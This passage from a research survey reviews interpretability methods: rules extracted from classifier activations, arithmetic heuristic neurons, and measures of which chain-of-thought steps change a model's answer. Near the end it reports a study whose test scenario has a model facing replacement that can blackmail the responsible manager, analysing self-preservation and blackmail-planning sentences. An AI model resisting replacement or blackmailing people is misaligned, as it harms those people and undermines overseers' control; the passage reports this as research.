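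The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer on average. Gao and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 encyclopedia passages. J_ℓ converts h into the form that the last layer uses, the function norm rescales the result, and U is the model's own matrix for turning last-layer numbers into token scores. The lens is approximate and misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

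J-Miner builds a rule from these scores as follows:

1. It takes the three top-scoring words at every token of the text, in each of the last ten layers.
2. It discards words that name the task or its labels, such as "spam". Each remaining word becomes a variable that is 1 if the word appears anywhere in the readouts for a text and 0 otherwise.
3. It gives each word v that appears for at least 3% of texts a selection score, Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|. Here π₁(v) is the share of texts with the word among those the classifier puts in class 1, and π₀(v) is the same share for class 0. It keeps the 16 words with the highest scores.
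4. It fits a scorecard, z = b + w₁c₁ + … + w₁₆c₁₆, where cⱼ is the variable for word j. The rule predicts class 1 if z is above zero. The weights come from a logistic regression on the classifier's answers, not on the correct labels.

Suppose "cash" appears in the readouts for 60% of the messages that the classifier calls spam and 5% of the others. The word's selection score is 0.55. If the classifier calls half of all messages spam, the rule "spam if 'cash' appears" agrees with the classifier 77.5% of the time.

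A word can appear in the readouts without being in the text. For the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the readouts include "worse" and also "amazing", which the lens finds at "soooo". "Amazing" raises the score for a positive message, but "bad" and "worse" lower it more, so the rule predicts "negative", as the classifier does. On average, the text contains the word in only 9.8% of the cases where its variable is 1.

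The table shows the rules' fidelity on new texts. The last column is for a scorecard that uses words from the text itself.

| Task | One variable | 16 variables | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 95.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
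| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

On four of these tasks, Gao and colleagues also tested larger Qwen models with 2 and 4 billion parameters and three other small models, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-4-mini. Fidelity with 16 variables ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%.

#### The classifier's mistakes

The classifiers' mistakes are a better test of the rules than overall fidelity, and the same would be true for ProtoSurE. The six classifiers made 281 mistakes on the test texts, and the rules gave the same wrong answer in 186 cases (66.2%). When the classifiers were right, the rules agreed with them about 90% of the time.

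Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 variables for each task but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers. Average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and the refitted rules still reproduced 179 of the classifier's 281 mistakes (63.7%), only seven fewer than before. The weights seem to show how the 16 variables relate to the task more than how this classifier combines them.

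The variables may still contain information about the classifier, since they come from its activations and its answers determined which ones J-Miner kept. Alternatively, the texts may be ambiguous or mislabelled, so that most reasonable rules would misclassify them. Reading the same variables from a second classifier trained on the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

#### Deleting words

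In another test, Gao and colleagues deleted from each text the words where the lens had found the variable with the largest effect on the score. If that variable counted towards "toxic", the classifier should then lean less towards "toxic". Averaged over the six tasks, the classifier's output moved in the predicted direction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 48.5% when they deleted the same number of random words. In one comment, the lens found the variable "hate" at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words reversed the classification, while deleting "won" and "best" did not.

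The gain over random deletion was statistically significant on every task, but the prediction still failed in about four cases out of ten. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that deleting words can change several variables at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of one. Ablating a single variable in the activations would test the rule more directly.

#### Different variables, similar fidelity

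Some evidence suggests that the variables reflect more than an answer the model has already reached. At the first of the ten layers, 16-variable rules matched 83 to 89% of the classifier's answers on sentiment, film reviews and toxicity. Reading the answer directly from the end of the prompt at that layer gave the right one only 55 to 60% of the time.

These 16 variables may not be the ones the classifier uses, since rules with very different conditions can match it about equally well. On four tasks, a simpler lens without the matrix J_ℓ gave rules with an average fidelity of 90.8%, slightly above the Jacobian lens's 89.9%. Only 24 of the simpler lens's 64 selected variables were complete English words, compared with 63 of 64 for the Jacobian lens.

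Gao and colleagues also trained a small network with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the rules could run without the classifier. With the predicted variables, average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. Training the network on the classifier's verdicts as well raised fidelity to 93.3%, although the predicted variables became less accurate overall as descriptions of the classifier's activations, with all 16 correct for only 17.1% of texts.

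### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used ablation more directly in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to study whether language models do simple arithmetic by following a general procedure, like the column addition taught in schools, or by memorising answers. They studied four open-weight models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3 8B.

Nikankin and colleagues first replaced single activations with their values from a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In each layer of the second half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (single activations inside an MLP), or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. For the problem 226 − 68, one such neuron is highly active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in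 that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because many of these small effects add up. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

Each neuron acts like a rule, for example "if the result is between 150 and 180, favour numbers in that range". A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. The researchers tested the rules by setting all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that met the rule's condition, and by less on other problems. This supports the rules, because the researchers could use them to predict which problems would be affected most. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer.

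The same neurons appear to be involved when a problem's format changes. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same problems as equations, Python code and short stories. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but not in another. Copying the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of such errors in addition and subtraction. This is weaker evidence about how the model calculates, because the layers containing these neurons already hold the answer in a readable form, and the copied activations may just transfer that answer.

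Researchers still disagree about whether heuristics are the whole explanation. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps and lists evidence for algorithms, including parts of models that handle carrying. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for the different digits of a result and concludes that models also use structured procedures. The two accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be part of a heuristic or a structured procedure. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their heuristics as patterns that people can recognise, so their choices partly determine the form of the rules.

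### MechaRule: when does an activation matter?

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* automates the search for such rules. Its method, MechaRule, looks for activations whose ablation changes an answer, then learns a rule for when this happens. The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They ablated the numbers that an MLP adds to a token's list, not the neurons inside the MLP.

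In arithmetic, the models solved problems with two numbers of up to 299 and one of the four basic operations. The method has four stages:

1. A language model compares correctly and incorrectly answered problems and proposes conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". RuleSHAP combines them into rules that predict when the model under study answers correctly.
2. For each rule, MechaRule selects up to 64 problems that satisfy it and 64 that do not. The model must have answered all of them correctly, or all of them incorrectly in a separate run. A fast approximation based on gradients shortlists the activations to test, which left about 43,000 for Qwen2-1.5B.
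3. MechaRule ablates activations while the model writes its answer, replacing them with their averages over 256 prompts. It keeps those that may change at least 20% of the answers in either set.
4. For each activation it keeps, RuleSHAP learns a rule that predicts which answers the ablation changes.

#### The group search

The third stage would be slow if it tested every activation separately, so MechaRule starts with all the candidates in a layer and ablates them together. For each of the two sets of problems, it calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of answers that change. If both limits are below 20%, it drops the whole group. Otherwise, it splits the group in two and repeats the test on each half, until only single activations remain. If only one of 1,024 activations matters, this takes at most 21 ablations.

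In one early layer of Qwen2-7B, ablating a group of 475 activations reduced accuracy from 100% to 1% on one set of problems and 0% on the other. Ablating one half left accuracy at 84% and 81%, while ablating the other half reduced it to 0% and 1%. Ablating just one activation in that second half reduced accuracy to 3% and 0%. The search works well in such cases because the single activation's effect is still visible when the whole group is ablated. It can miss an activation if the rest of the group hides its effect.

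The researchers measured how many it misses by ablating each shortlisted activation separately, for one starting rule per model and direction. An activation counts as "strong" in the table if ablating it changes at least half of the answers in one of the sets.

| Model | Change in the answer | Ablations needed, compared with testing each activation | Activations found | Strong activations found |
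|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | right to wrong | 1.96% | 120 of 160 | 48 of 48 |
| Qwen2-7B | wrong to right | 1.46% | 11 of 168 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | right to wrong | 2.63% | 38 of 38 | 17 of 17 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | wrong to right | 0.42% | 3 of 23 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-J | right to wrong | 4.06% | 298 of 398 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-J | wrong to right | 0.41% | 10 of 16 | 7 of 8 |

The search found 456 of the 596 activations whose ablation makes correct answers wrong, including every strong one, but only 24 of the 207 whose ablation corrects wrong answers. An investigator could use it to find what correct answers depend on, but would miss most of the activations that cause errors.

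#### How good the rules are

In arithmetic, MechaRule found 485 influential activations across the three models. For 241 of them, it learned a rule with an MCC of at least 0.70 on problems held back for testing. Across all the paper's settings, 399 of 1,749 activations had such a rule. There is evidence that the other 1,350 are also influential, but no reliable description of when.

The counts are uncertain. The search keeps an activation if the upper confidence limit on its effect reaches 20%, so the measured effect can be below 20%. It kept one activation even though ablating it changed at most 11% of the answers in either set. With Qwen2-7B, 114 activations had a rule that reached 0.70 on the held-back problems, but only 41 did when the researchers selected and scored the rules on all eligible problems. Rules usually score higher on the data used to select them, so some of the held-back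 scores may be high by chance.

The starting rules from the first stage help less than one would expect from the method's design. When the researchers learned these rules from shuffled labels, the number of activations with a good final rule fell from 399 to 124 across all settings. But when they used no starting rules and instead grouped the inputs by how similar the model's activations were, the number was still 342.

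The final rules predict when damaging an activation changes the answer, which isn't necessarily when the model normally relies on it. The paper acknowledges that ablation shows an activation is necessary, not that it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Ablating one activation reduced accuracy to almost zero on both sets. The model may need that activation to work at all, in which case the result reveals little about arithmetic.

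Results also depend on the replacement value. When the researchers replaced activations with the nearest observed value instead of the exact average, the number of activations with any final rule fell from 135 to 50 for Qwen2-7B. Some of the original effects may therefore have come from unusual combinations of values.

Different white-box methods can also identify different parts of the same model as important. Of the 50 activations with the strongest ablation effects in Qwen2-7B, 42 were in two early layers. Of the top 50 in the gradient-based ranking, none were in those two layers and 37 were in a single late layer. The researchers suggest that gradients favour activations close to the output, while ablation identifies those the answer depends on. Nikankin and colleagues focused on later layers, so they may have described only the last part of the calculation.

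### Rules for attention features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules from a model's weights instead of fitting them to its answers. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. They try to explain how attention weights arise, whereas other researchers use attention weights to judge which reasoning steps matter.

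For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for every head. This network rewrites the head's output as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2,048. They aimed to describe when each feature is active.

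A feature's activity at token t is approximately

Σᵢ aₜ,ᵢ × vᵢ, or zero if this sum is negative,

where aₜ,ᵢ is the attention from token t to token i, and vᵢ is a value score for how strongly token i promotes the feature. Friedman and colleagues calculate value scores and attention scores for pairs of input features from the head's weights. This produces three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule makes a feature active when one token follows another, with any text between them. One feature responds to "then" after "If".
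- An absence rule adds an exception. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

The weights show how the exception for "twitter" arises. From "com", "twitter" has an attention score of 0.097 and a value score of −0.007, while "://" has an attention score of 0.079 and a value score of 0.119. "Twitter" hardly suppresses the feature directly, but it draws attention away from "://", which would otherwise activate the feature. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this.

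Skip-gram rules fit best, and about 100 of them describe most features well. They work better in early layers than in later ones. However, the test was fairly easy because the rules had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it. Random texts rarely resemble the pattern, so the test seldom exposed overly broad rules, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge.

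Absence rules are common but harder to capture. The paper gives figures from over a quarter to over a third for the share of first-layer features with a distracting token, and the share grows in later layers. In a first-layer experiment, adding the distracting token to the start of a text reduced the feature's activity, and more copies reduced it further. The paper gives only a few examples of counting rules.

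Unlike J-Miner and MechaRule, this method ties its conditions to specific weights. But a full description of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would need about 29 million rules, at 100 rules for each of nearly 300,000 features. These rules would still leave out the MLPs, and they would predict when features are active rather than which word the model writes next.

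## Measuring which reasoning steps change the answer

A model that writes a chain of thought may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, too many to explain with rules about single activations. Researchers instead test individual steps by deleting a step, or stopping the model at that point, and checking whether the answer changes. Most of the evidence again comes from small open-weight models.

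### Four measures and one short chain

Suppose a shop takes 20% off a £50 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price. A model has to work out the final price, and writes:

1. I'll apply the discounts one after the other.
2. 20% off £50 leaves £40.
3. 10% off £40 leaves £36.
4. Check: 50 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36.

It answers £36. The tempting mistake is to add the two discounts, take off 30% and answer £35.

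Researchers measure the importance of a step in four main ways:

- Deletion removes the step from the finished chain and has the model answer from what is left.
- A forced answer stops the model before and after the step and makes it answer at once.
- Resampling has the model write a different step in the same place and continue freely to an answer.
- Advantage is the change in the chance of reaching the original answer once the model has written the step, again with the model continuing freely.

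The table gives invented results for the coat.

| Step | Does deleting it change the answer? | Rise in the chance of £36 if forced to answer | Resampling score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | no | 0 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 2. First discount | no | 0.30 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| 3. Second discount | no | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Check | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting one step at a time identifies no important step, because steps 3 and 4 both state the answer and one of them always remains. The forced answers identify step 3 as the important one, because it raises the chance of £36 from 0.40 to 0.99. Advantage is largest for step 1, which writes down the plan and raises the chance of £36 from 0.50 to 0.97. The chance starts at 0.50 because half of the model's continuations apply the discounts in turn and half add them.

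Step 2 has the highest resampling score. After step 1, only two continuations in 100 take a different direction. Both add the discounts after all and end in £35. Since the model nearly always writes step 2 anyway, the step's advantage is only 0.02.

### Deleting steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran deletion tests on 16 models and up to six tasks. They asked each model to reason step by step, split its response into sentences and then asked two follow-up questions about every sentence. One showed the model all the other sentences, and the other showed it that sentence alone. From the answers they calculate

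necessity = share of steps whose removal changes the answer

sufficiency = share of steps that reproduce the answer alone

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

For the coat, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 0.5 because the answer can be read from either step 3 or step 4. The score is therefore 0. If removing two steps out of six changed the answer and one step alone reproduced it, the score would be 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28.

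The table shows nine of the models. Newer versions have since replaced most of them. The tasks are judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school maths problems.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Sentiment: score | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency | Maths: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.013 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
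| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 0.004 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 0.002 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 0.034 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.000 | 15.7% | 83.1% | 0.027 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 0.084 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 68.0% | 0.020 | 88.7% | 11.1% | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 0.214 | 92.5% | 6.7% | 0.863 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |

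Basu and Chakraborty measure necessity and also test whether reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points over a direct answer. They call a chain genuine reasoning if it passes this test and more than 20% of its steps are necessary, scaffolding if accuracy rises but few steps are necessary, and decorative if neither condition holds. They conclude that most of these models write decorative chains and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, as in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, is the best predictor of genuine reasoning.

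Some of the figures look like measurement errors. Sentiment has only two answers, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched its original answer in only 1.6% of the single-step tests, even though each test also showed it the full review. A lack of information cannot push agreement that far below chance. More likely, many responses contained no answer the software could read, and the analysis counted them as changed answers. This would also inflate the necessity scores.

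Kimi-K2.5's accuracy without reasoning raises the same suspicion. In a check with three prompt formats, the model scored 0% on sentiment, where always answering "positive" would score about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty infer that it cannot answer without writing out steps, and they use such gaps in accuracy to identify scaffolding. The way answers are read can change the results a lot. When they corrected one fault in it, Claude Opus's necessity on a news-topic task fell from 73% to 3.5%.

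The o4-mini results have a further problem because OpenAI withholds the model's raw reasoning. The tested sentences come instead from the visible response, which the model writes after its hidden chain of thought.

Steps that contributed to the original answer can still score low on necessity, because every follow-up question repeats the original problem and a capable model can solve an easy one again without them. Necessity was higher when the judgment was less obvious. For invented reviews with a single cue, it was 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3% for Claude Opus. When the cues conflicted, as in a review that complains of terrible acting but praises a beautiful story, it was 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 35% for Claude Opus.

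*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports similarly low necessity on competition maths. For four models and at every level of difficulty, more than 90% of steps could be removed individually without changing the answer. But a separate judge model produced these answers, so the result shows whether a reader can recover the answer from the shortened text.

Deletion tests measure only whether the model needs a step once the chain is finished, so they can miss steps that were useful while the model was writing. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) had two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answer school maths problems after each step. After the first step, they were right less than 5% as often as after the full chain, and accuracy then rose gradually. The paper concludes that the steps contribute to the calculation during writing but serve only as justification once the model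 reads its answer off the completed chain.

### Shapley scores for worked examples

Deleting one step at a time also misses steps that duplicate each other. Shapley values take every combination of steps into account, and Naudot and colleagues suggested using them for chains of thought. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead applies them to the worked examples that a user puts in a prompt to show a model how to reason. It treats each mathematical expression in an example, such as "6/3 = 2", as one part and always keeps the surrounding words in place. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) similarly scores the steps in a model's training examples.

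The method samples at most m combinations of each size, which takes up to 2mn² queries for n expressions. With 16 expressions and m = 10, that is 5,120 queries, compared with about 131,000 for the exact calculation. A combination's value is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the printed formula ranks wrong answers above right ones. However, Xin and colleagues also describe the value as an average of logits, the network's raw scores, which can be positive, so the calculation they ran may differ from the formula.

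The measure is the number of expressions whose Shapley value, averaged over many problems, is positive. This number should correlate with the model's accuracy across prompts with different worked examples. The table gives average correlations over five maths data sets and prompts with one, two or four examples.

| Model | Expressions with positive Shapley values | All expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.51 | 0.14 |
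| Llama-3-8B | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | −0.10 |

The Shapley count does better on average, but its individual correlations range from −0.63 to 0.82. Counting the expressions works equally well for both Llama models with one worked example on the GSM8K data set.

Xin and colleagues also edited the examples and found that changing the highest-scoring expression generally hurt accuracy more than changing the lowest-scoring one. However, both deleting an expression and putting an error in it sometimes made little difference. The scores apply to text that a user supplies, so they do not identify the important steps in the chain that the model then writes.

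### Stopping the model after each step

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured forced answers from three open-weight models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B) on maths, logic puzzles and science questions. They cut each reasoning chain after every sentence, closed the reasoning block and added the start of a final answer for the model to complete. They recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it.

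Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Gemma and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) similarly reports that five models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after their trial answer first matched the final one.

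After the boundary, the models often questioned and rechecked the answer, but their forced answers hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test the idea, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for difficult competition problems by up to 5 in either direction. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

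| Share of numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also cut off everything after the boundary, so the model had no intact text to recover from, but they left the earlier part unchanged when they altered the later numbers. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model does make some use of that text.

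The finding that late checks change nothing also follows partly from how the boundary is defined. If a check overturns an answer, that answer counts as a "mid-guess" and the boundary usually comes later, so the checks after the boundary are mostly ones that confirmed the answer. The analysis also includes only chains where the model answered wrongly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their added text pushes the model to commit to an answer, and that later steps may have other functions, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

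They also trained small classifiers to recognise from the activations when the model had settled on its final answer. On one maths data set, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the classifiers' first signal cut its reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row cut the tokens by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy.

The coat example shows a more basic weakness of forced answers, which is that they credit the step that makes the answer available, even if an earlier decision made that step almost inevitable.

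### Resampling from a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence Sᵢ, they compare two sets of 100 rollouts. The first set starts just after Sᵢ. The second starts just before it, so the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place and continues from there. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

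Here A is the final answer in rollouts that keep Sᵢ, A′ is the final answer in rollouts that replace it, and Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)) over all answers a, which is 0 if p and q are identical.

The formula leaves out similar replacements because they reveal little about the effect of removing a sentence. In the coat example, half of the replacements for step 1 restate that the discounts apply in turn. If the formula included these replacements, the step's score would fall from 3.3 to 1.1. Step 2's score would fall from 4.6 to 0.01, because 98 of its 100 replacements say the same thing as the original.

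The filter can leave very few rollouts. The score of 4.6 is based on only two, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten. They compare meanings numerically, much as ProtoSurE does, and count two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8. This can miss small but important differences, so "20% off £50 leaves £45" might well count as similar to the correct step.

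#### Plans and changes of direction

The main experiment used one open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, the researchers analysed one chain with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, 20 chains in all. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence would take nearly 290,000 rollouts. They left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

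Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had high counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, but calculations scored highest when importance was measured with forced answers on the same chains. The two measures differ in the same way on steps 1 and 3 of the coat example. A model with 8 billion parameters gave similar results on the same ten problems. This tests whether the results depend on the model, but not whether they depend on the choice of problems.

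One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which would give 20 because it overlooks a leading zero. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of rollouts with the right answer steadily falls. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rises sharply. Forced answers do not show this rise, since the model has not yet done any of the conversion.

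#### Weak agreement with attention

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to look for important sentences. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence got from these heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart.

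Bogdan and colleagues consider the second correlation, 0.2, substantial because the measures capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. But at that level, one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Both figures concern effects on later sentences, so they do not show that attention identifies the steps that matter for the final answer. Self-checking sentences, for example, received a lot of attention from the receiver heads but had relatively low counterfactual importance.

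### The advantage of a step

A KL divergence shows that a step changed the distribution of answers, but not whether it made a particular answer more likely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure from reinforcement learning that does. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues freely from text s. The advantage of adding step a is

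A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

The steps' advantages add up to the total change in probability from the start of the chain to the end. For the coat, they add up to 0.49, the difference between 0.50 and 0.99. Shapley values also add up to a total change, but they average over all orders, while advantages use only the order in which the model wrote the steps.

Du and colleagues estimated V from 50 rollouts at each step. If the true probability is 0.5, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.1. The smallest effect they wanted to detect was also 0.1, so they looked for shifts that lasted several steps instead of comparing individual pairs of estimates. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% certain that it changed the probability by more than 0.1.

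Consequential steps are rare. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open-weight model that can answer with or without an extended "thinking mode". About 2% of its steps on maths problems were consequential with thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. In correct responses, the steps most often consequential were expressions of doubt and self-checks without thinking mode, and calculations and expressions of doubt with it. These results agree with Bogdan and colleagues' result on backtracking but give calculations a larger role.

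#### High chances from the first step

Du and colleagues also measured how the chance of a correct answer changed over a response. They call the chance high when it is reliably above 50%, which takes about 32 correct rollouts out of 50. The chance stayed high from the first step to the last in 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. With thinking mode off, increasing the model size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised the share from 25% to 39%.

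Du and colleagues' measurements do not fully support their conclusion that thinking and scale ensure that more problems "are effectively solved before the response begins". They estimate the probability at the first step from rollouts in which the model still writes out its reasoning. A high value shows that this reasoning reliably succeeds, but the model may still need it to find the answer. Forcing an answer at the start would test whether it does. They also left out thinking-mode responses with more than 600 steps, 19% of the total. If these were mostly attempts at hard problems, the 61% figure is too high.

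#### Judging importance from the text

In one response to a geometry problem, the model twice suspects that it has made a mistake. It first decides to check how it set up the problem, and later wonders whether it has the wrong coordinates for point A. The second sentence led the model to a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. The first did not change that chance, although the two sentences look equally important.

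To test whether a reader could tell such steps apart, Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters to rate the advantage of every step. They also trained versions of these models to predict it. They scored each model by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the model ranks the few consequential steps above the others. Random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect model would score below 1 because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts, so they calculated a noise ceiling by using half the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half.

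The best untrained judge scored only a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped mainly on responses with a wrong answer, where scores reached 0.28 to 0.30 against a ceiling of about 0.6. On correct responses, scores were 0.065 to 0.10 against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. Scores may be higher on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those responses is often the sentence that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

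Larger models might do better, so the experiment does not establish how much information the text contains. There is still reason to expect a limit, because advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the chain does not include. This is a problem for anyone who reads a chain of thought and picks out the sentences that seem decisive.

### When several routes lead to the same answer

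A step may score zero because the model ignores it or because other text provides the same information, as when two retrieved documents both contain the answer. Deleting both step 3 and step 4 of the coat example lowers the chance of £36 from 0.99 to 0.40, so the model was using at least one of them.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this explanation for their low scores, but their argument reverses an inequality. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, each sufficient, then removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes, so necessity can be at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would require at least 1,000 routes, which they consider implausible. But if necessity is at most 1/k, a necessity of 0.1% means that k is at most 1,000. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because whenever a deletion damages one,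 the other still gives the answer.

A low advantage is also ambiguous, because the model may still need the step. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. The step that works out one part of the expression may be essential, because a substantially different step could lead to a wrong answer. But if the model reliably writes a suitable step, the chance of the right answer is the same before and after it, and the advantage is zero. Du and colleagues consider this the correct result, because the step does not make the answer more predictable.

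Resampling is also difficult because a model may restate the removed idea later in the chain. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure a sentence's importance using only rollouts in which nothing similar to it reappears. They also count how many resamplings it takes before the idea stops reappearing, and call this number its resilience. Their main test gave four open-weight models a fictional office scenario in which the model faces replacement and can blackmail the manager responsible. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four resamplings and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

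The stricter filter can bias the results because it selects rollouts by what the model writes later. A rollout may never return to a blackmail plan because something else had already made blackmail unlikely. The planning sentences could then appear more influential than they are. This is less of a concern for the near-zero result for self-preservation, since the same selection would tend to exaggerate its effect too.

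Another way to test a step is to insert a sentence, but the result depends on where the sentence comes from. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences of doubt, or sentences from other chains, changed the decision much less than sentences resampled from the model at that point. A small effect may therefore mean only that the model disregarded text that did not fit. The pattern was less clear in maths, where handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan more often than resampled ones (65% against 55%).

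A low score for a sentence shows that the model would have given the same answer without that exact sentence. The model may still have used the information in it. Testing this requires removing every step that could supply the same information, as in experiments on the game four-in-a-row that delete whole branches of a model's written search.

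## Turning a chain of thought into a tree or graph

In a long chain of thought, a model may propose a solution, drop it and return to it much later, so an investigator who wants to delete every step about that solution must first find them all. Some researchers therefore have a second language model convert the text into a structure that puts all the steps about one option on the same branch. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes a chain of thought as a search tree written out in a single line, in which the model extends a partial solution, abandons it when it fails and goes back to try another.

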